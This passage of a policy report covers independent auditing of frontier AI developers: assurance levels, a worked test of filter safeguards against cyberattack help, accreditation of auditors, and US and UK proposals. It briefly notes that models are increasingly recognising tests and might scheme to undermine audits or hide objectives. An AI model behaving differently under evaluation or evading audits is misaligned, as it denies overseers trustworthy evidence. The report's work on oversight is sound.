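| AAL-1 (limited) | Usually a few weeks, on one AI system | Several versions of the model through an interface, with filters that the auditor can switch off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks |
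| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, on one or more systems and the company's practices | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, safety documents, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, on the whole company | White-box access to every model, the training data, and any record or employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
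| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, on the whole company | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware, and surprise visits | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has a completely new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They intend AAL-4 for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

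They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. An AAL-1 audit would cost about as much as the $367,000 FedRAMP assessor's bill that one cloud provider reported to GAO. Any company that Illinois will audit could easily afford $1 million, so finding enough qualified people is likely to be harder than paying them.

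The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still miss dangers outside that assessment. A developer's public chatbot may be well protected while a preview version for business partners has no filters. Someone may relax a filter the week after the audit. The company may also guard its public service but store the model's weights insecurely, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of the safeguards. FedRAMP assessors, by contrast, stay within a boundary drawn around one service.

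### A claim about cyberattacks at AAL-1 and AAL-2

Suppose a developer claims that "our safeguards block assistance with cyberattacks". An AAL-1 auditor could first switch off the filters and ask for help with 500 attacks. If the model gives working help with 300 of them, the safeguards have something to block. The auditor then repeats those 300 requests with the filters on, and six still succeed. Specialists spend a few days looking for other ways around the filters. The company states in writing that every customer gets the same protection, and the auditor accepts this.

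The audit disproved the claim as worded, because the safeguards did not block six of the requests. The auditor could support a weaker claim, that the safeguards blocked 98% of the requests in this test that would otherwise have succeeded. This figure is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would work against a criminal with more time than the auditor had.

At AAL-2, the auditor has months for the audit. The developer supplies a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. The auditor reruns a sample of the tests behind it and designs harder attacks. The auditor also uses a statistical fingerprint to check that customers get the model that was tested, reads records of past incidents, and interviews the staff who respond to alerts. This work might reveal problems that an AAL-1 auditor would probably miss, such as that one large customer has an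 exemption from the filters, or that at busy times some requests go to a smaller model with weaker protection.

The AAL-2 auditor could then report how well the safeguards worked in the deployments it examined and whether the company followed its own procedures. It could still miss an exempt customer outside its sample, and it could not rule out new ways round the filters. The higher levels increase confidence in the company's honesty much more than in the model's behaviour on inputs nobody has tried.

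Brundage and colleagues count an early METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026. METR's later assessment of research at Anthropic used internal data and staff interviews, as an AAL-2 audit would, but it measured the pace of research rather than the strength of safeguards.

### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible

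At AAL-3, the auditor must be confident that the company has left out nothing important. This is difficult because a small act can have large consequences. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

One partial solution is compute accounting, or tracking what a company's computers were used for. If a company performed 10²⁷ operations in a quarter and the auditor could account for 95% of them, 5 × 10²⁵ would remain. That is half the Illinois law's training threshold for a frontier model, so the company could not have secretly trained a new one from scratch that quarter. But it could have retrained an existing model to remove its safeguards, which takes far less computing. The accounting is also hard to do reliably.

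The auditor's conclusions must stay true over time, so AAL-3 and AAL-4 need monitoring that detects important changes soon after they happen. Much of the information that would reassure an outsider would also be useful to a thief. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but they are still too slow to use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations inside secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

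Brundage and colleagues also suggest simpler methods, such as background checks on auditors, rewards for whistleblowers, and auditors who work inside the company. These could begin sooner but would be hard to expand. Apollo Research's four-month project inside OpenAI is a step toward auditors working inside companies, but it covers only agreed parts of OpenAI's work, while an AAL-3 auditor could examine any part of it over several years.

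In January 2026, the proposal forecast that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Both dates now look optimistic. The proposal also estimated that AI systems were at least a few months away from very sophisticated scheming to undermine audits. In the eleven months since, models have become better at recognising tests. The AAL-3 methods include research on the models' internals, but the experiments with planted faults give little reason to think this research would reliably expose a hidden objective.

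### Accrediting the auditors

The proposed accreditation programme would have several tiers. A basic credential would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, alignment, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. A firm would qualify through its accredited staff and its quality management system. People without the credential could do limited technical work under an accredited lead auditor, who would be responsible for the whole audit.

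A2LA also evaluates both people and firms, and FedRAMP requires a penetration tester on every full assessment. Specialty endorsements extend this idea to AI auditing, where hardly anyone is expert in everything. To audit the claim about cyberattacks, the lead auditor would need someone with the cybersecurity endorsement, but not a biologist.

The proposal doesn't describe the exams. The cybersecurity exam should be the easiest to write, since penetration testers already take practical tests with known answers. An alignment exam would be much harder because researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model has hidden goals. The programme could reasonably offer some endorsements years before others.

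To find enough auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose training academics and graduate students, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the income. Some of these students will want jobs at the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues recognise this revolving-door problem but do not settle the details.

### An auditor of auditors

The proposal also recommends a non-profit body to check accredited firms' work, because accreditation shows only that a firm can do good work. The body would be modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, inspect audits, withdraw accreditation, and fine auditors or refer serious violations for enforcement. A government would approve its standards, but as a private body it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI developers for staff.

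The proposed body would combine most of the roles that A2LA and FedRAMP now divide. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

The proposal would give outsiders significant representation on the body's board to keep the AI and auditing industries from controlling the body. It also suggests that several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that countries other than the United States would trust the results. However, Congress is unlikely to give foreign governments a say over a body that can fine American firms.

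Until there is a law, the proposal would rely on watchdogs funded by philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies to publish assessments of audit quality. A watchdog funded mainly by AI companies would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors it assessed.

### Findings that lapse

Under the proposal, each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safeguard settings and how customers access it. If one of these changed materially, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. Auditors would examine areas that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor settings that can change at any time.

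The lapsing rule is much stricter than FedRAMP's, which lets a provider add a new model and tell its customers afterwards. Under the lapsing rule, a finding that the old model kept job reviewers' notes private would stop applying when the provider added the new model.

Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Accountants have rough thresholds for when an error in a company's accounts matters, but there is no agreed equivalent for a change in a model. If the threshold is too low, findings will be out of date most of the time. A developer that makes a material change every 30 days and waits 21 days for each review would have a current finding only 30% of the time, and customers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous change could go unreviewed. Automated tests after every update would help if only a bad result or a major release led to a full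 review.

### Licensed verifiers in the draft federal law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft on 4 June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft for gathering comments before they introduced a bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire an IVO within a year of the law's enactment and be audited every six months.

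To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would make sure developers fix problems. CAISI's director would have to find that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models it audits.

The draft defines a model's risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping to cause a pandemic that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths, and the model might save more lives than that by speeding up medical research. Auditors would have to compare the expected deaths with the lives saved, but they can't estimate either number well, and whether the benefits justify the risk is a political question as much as a technical one. The licensing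 test is also too strict if read literally. No known method can ensure that a frontier model's risk is acceptable, so the director would have to interpret the test loosely to license anyone.

The draft is stronger on access and changes. Developers must give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO must report any material limit on what it could see. That reporting requirement would have put the 3PAOs' reported difficulties with Microsoft into the official file. If an IVO decides that new information or a change to a model has made an earlier finding invalid, it must tell CAISI within seven days, and the developer then has seven days to respond. This is similar to the lapsing rule, but it relies on the IVO noticing the change.

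| | FedRAMP | Brundage and colleagues | Draft federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves assessors | A2LA accredits them and FedRAMP recognises them | An accreditation programme, with a PCAOB-style body overseeing auditors | CAISI licenses them |
| Main evidence of competence | Staff qualifications and a practical exercise | A basic credential and specialty endorsements | A written plan of methods |
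| Checks on their work | A2LA reviews the firm and FedRAMP reviews the file | Inspections, possibly including repeat audits | CAISI reviews reports and can order another audit |
| When the system changes | The provider classifies the change, and only some changes need assessment | The finding is downgraded until an auditor reviews it | The IVO reports within seven days of deciding that a finding no longer holds |

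A developer could release a model without a favourable report from an IVO, and the draft sets no penalty for rejecting the IVO's recommendations. The developer would have to tell CAISI how it was responding, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or misrepresenting the results. The reports would go to CAISI and to state attorneys general who ask for them, but would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to publish a redacted copy.

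Licensed IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Auditors need some protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt a small firm that earned a modest fee. Brundage and colleagues also support legal protection, but only for auditors who follow best practice, and they warn against blanket immunity. The draft would protect even a careless licensed IVO. CAISI could revoke the licence, for example if models the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard, but this would not help the victims.

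The draft's timetable is tight. It allows up to five months to establish CAISI in law and appoint its director. That could leave seven months to write the rules, judge the applications and license the IVOs before developers had to hire them. By comparison, a new FedRAMP assessor spends at least a year in A2LA's programme. Unless Congress renewed it, the scheme would expire three years after enactment, after about four rounds of audits.

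For three years, the draft would also stop states from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

The two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

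According to a summary on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, only "very large" developers would need ongoing assessments by licensed IVOs. PolicyRisk, another tracker, lists the thresholds as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would therefore have needed an IVO under the June draft but not under the bill.

Unlike the draft's audit provisions, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so an alarming report from an IVO might lead to more than a recommendation. But BillTrack50 also reports that the bill would override state laws that impose new obligations on AI developers for audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. It would probably override the Illinois audit requirements, which also cover companies far below the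 "very large" thresholds.

Fathom, which promotes private verifiers, calls the bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification and praises its competitive marketplace. One of its staff also contributed to the January proposal. A marketplace could bring in new firms and better methods, but if developers choose among the IVOs, the IVOs will also compete to be convenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight "begins too late" without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Such records matter because an auditor who arrives six months after a release can't easily reconstruct why the company thought the model was safe.

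### The British roadmap

The British government treated third-party assessment partly as an industry to develop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It suggested this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to using AI, which would mean growth of about 30% a year.

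The roadmap considers both professional certification for individual assessors and accreditation for firms as ways to raise audit quality. FedRAMP uses both. An assessor who changes jobs keeps the certificate, but it doesn't show that the new employer keeps good records or resists pressure from clients. Accreditation covers the firm's procedures, but a firm can earn it with its best people and then send others to do the work.

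The number of companies overstates how many could audit a frontier developer, because independent assessors make up a relatively small part of the British market and few people anywhere specialise in testing frontier models. A market could grow by 30% a year mostly by selling paperwork, so Britain would need to measure audit quality as well as the industry's size. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026.

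### Whether accreditation would come too early

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of rules too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

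This criticism applies more to the bills in Congress than to the January proposal. The June draft's audits cover only catastrophic risk, so an IVO could ignore a chatbot that encouraged vulnerable people to harm themselves. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors also examine this kind of harm, emotional dependence on AI, misuse, accidents and security. They also warn against giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified firms. But a wider scope requires more kinds of expertise, and auditors may do a poor job on harms that are harder to measure.

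The group's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, raises a more basic problem. Assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they are supposed to, it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and there is little agreement about the main risks. The January proposal accepts much of this and says that no sufficiently detailed, generally accepted criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. It would therefore let auditors choose their own methods and change the scope of an audit as they learn more, and would add separate assessments of how particular organisations use a model.

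Accrediting people to use weak methods could make things worse. Firms would train their staff to pass the exam, developers would prepare for the approved tests, and everyone would have a reason to resist changing either. Customers might also trust an accredited auditor more than its methods deserved. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and want lasting goals with practices that can change quickly. The June draft would require CAISI to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete.

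Waiting to accredit auditors also has a drawback, because audits are going ahead anyway. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of this month, and Illinois's requirement begins in 2028. Without accreditation, each developer will decide for itself which auditors are competent, as New York's employers did.

The best compromise is to start by accrediting auditors in the skills least likely to go out of date, such as sampling and record-keeping. Endorsements for particular kinds of model testing could follow and expire after a year, because the tests soon become obsolete.

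Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. An accreditor could run this check before offering an endorsement in each specialty. If ten good teams examined the same model and disagreed about whether its safeguards worked, it would be too early to offer that endorsement, and auditors should state in any report on the subject that others might have reached a different conclusion.
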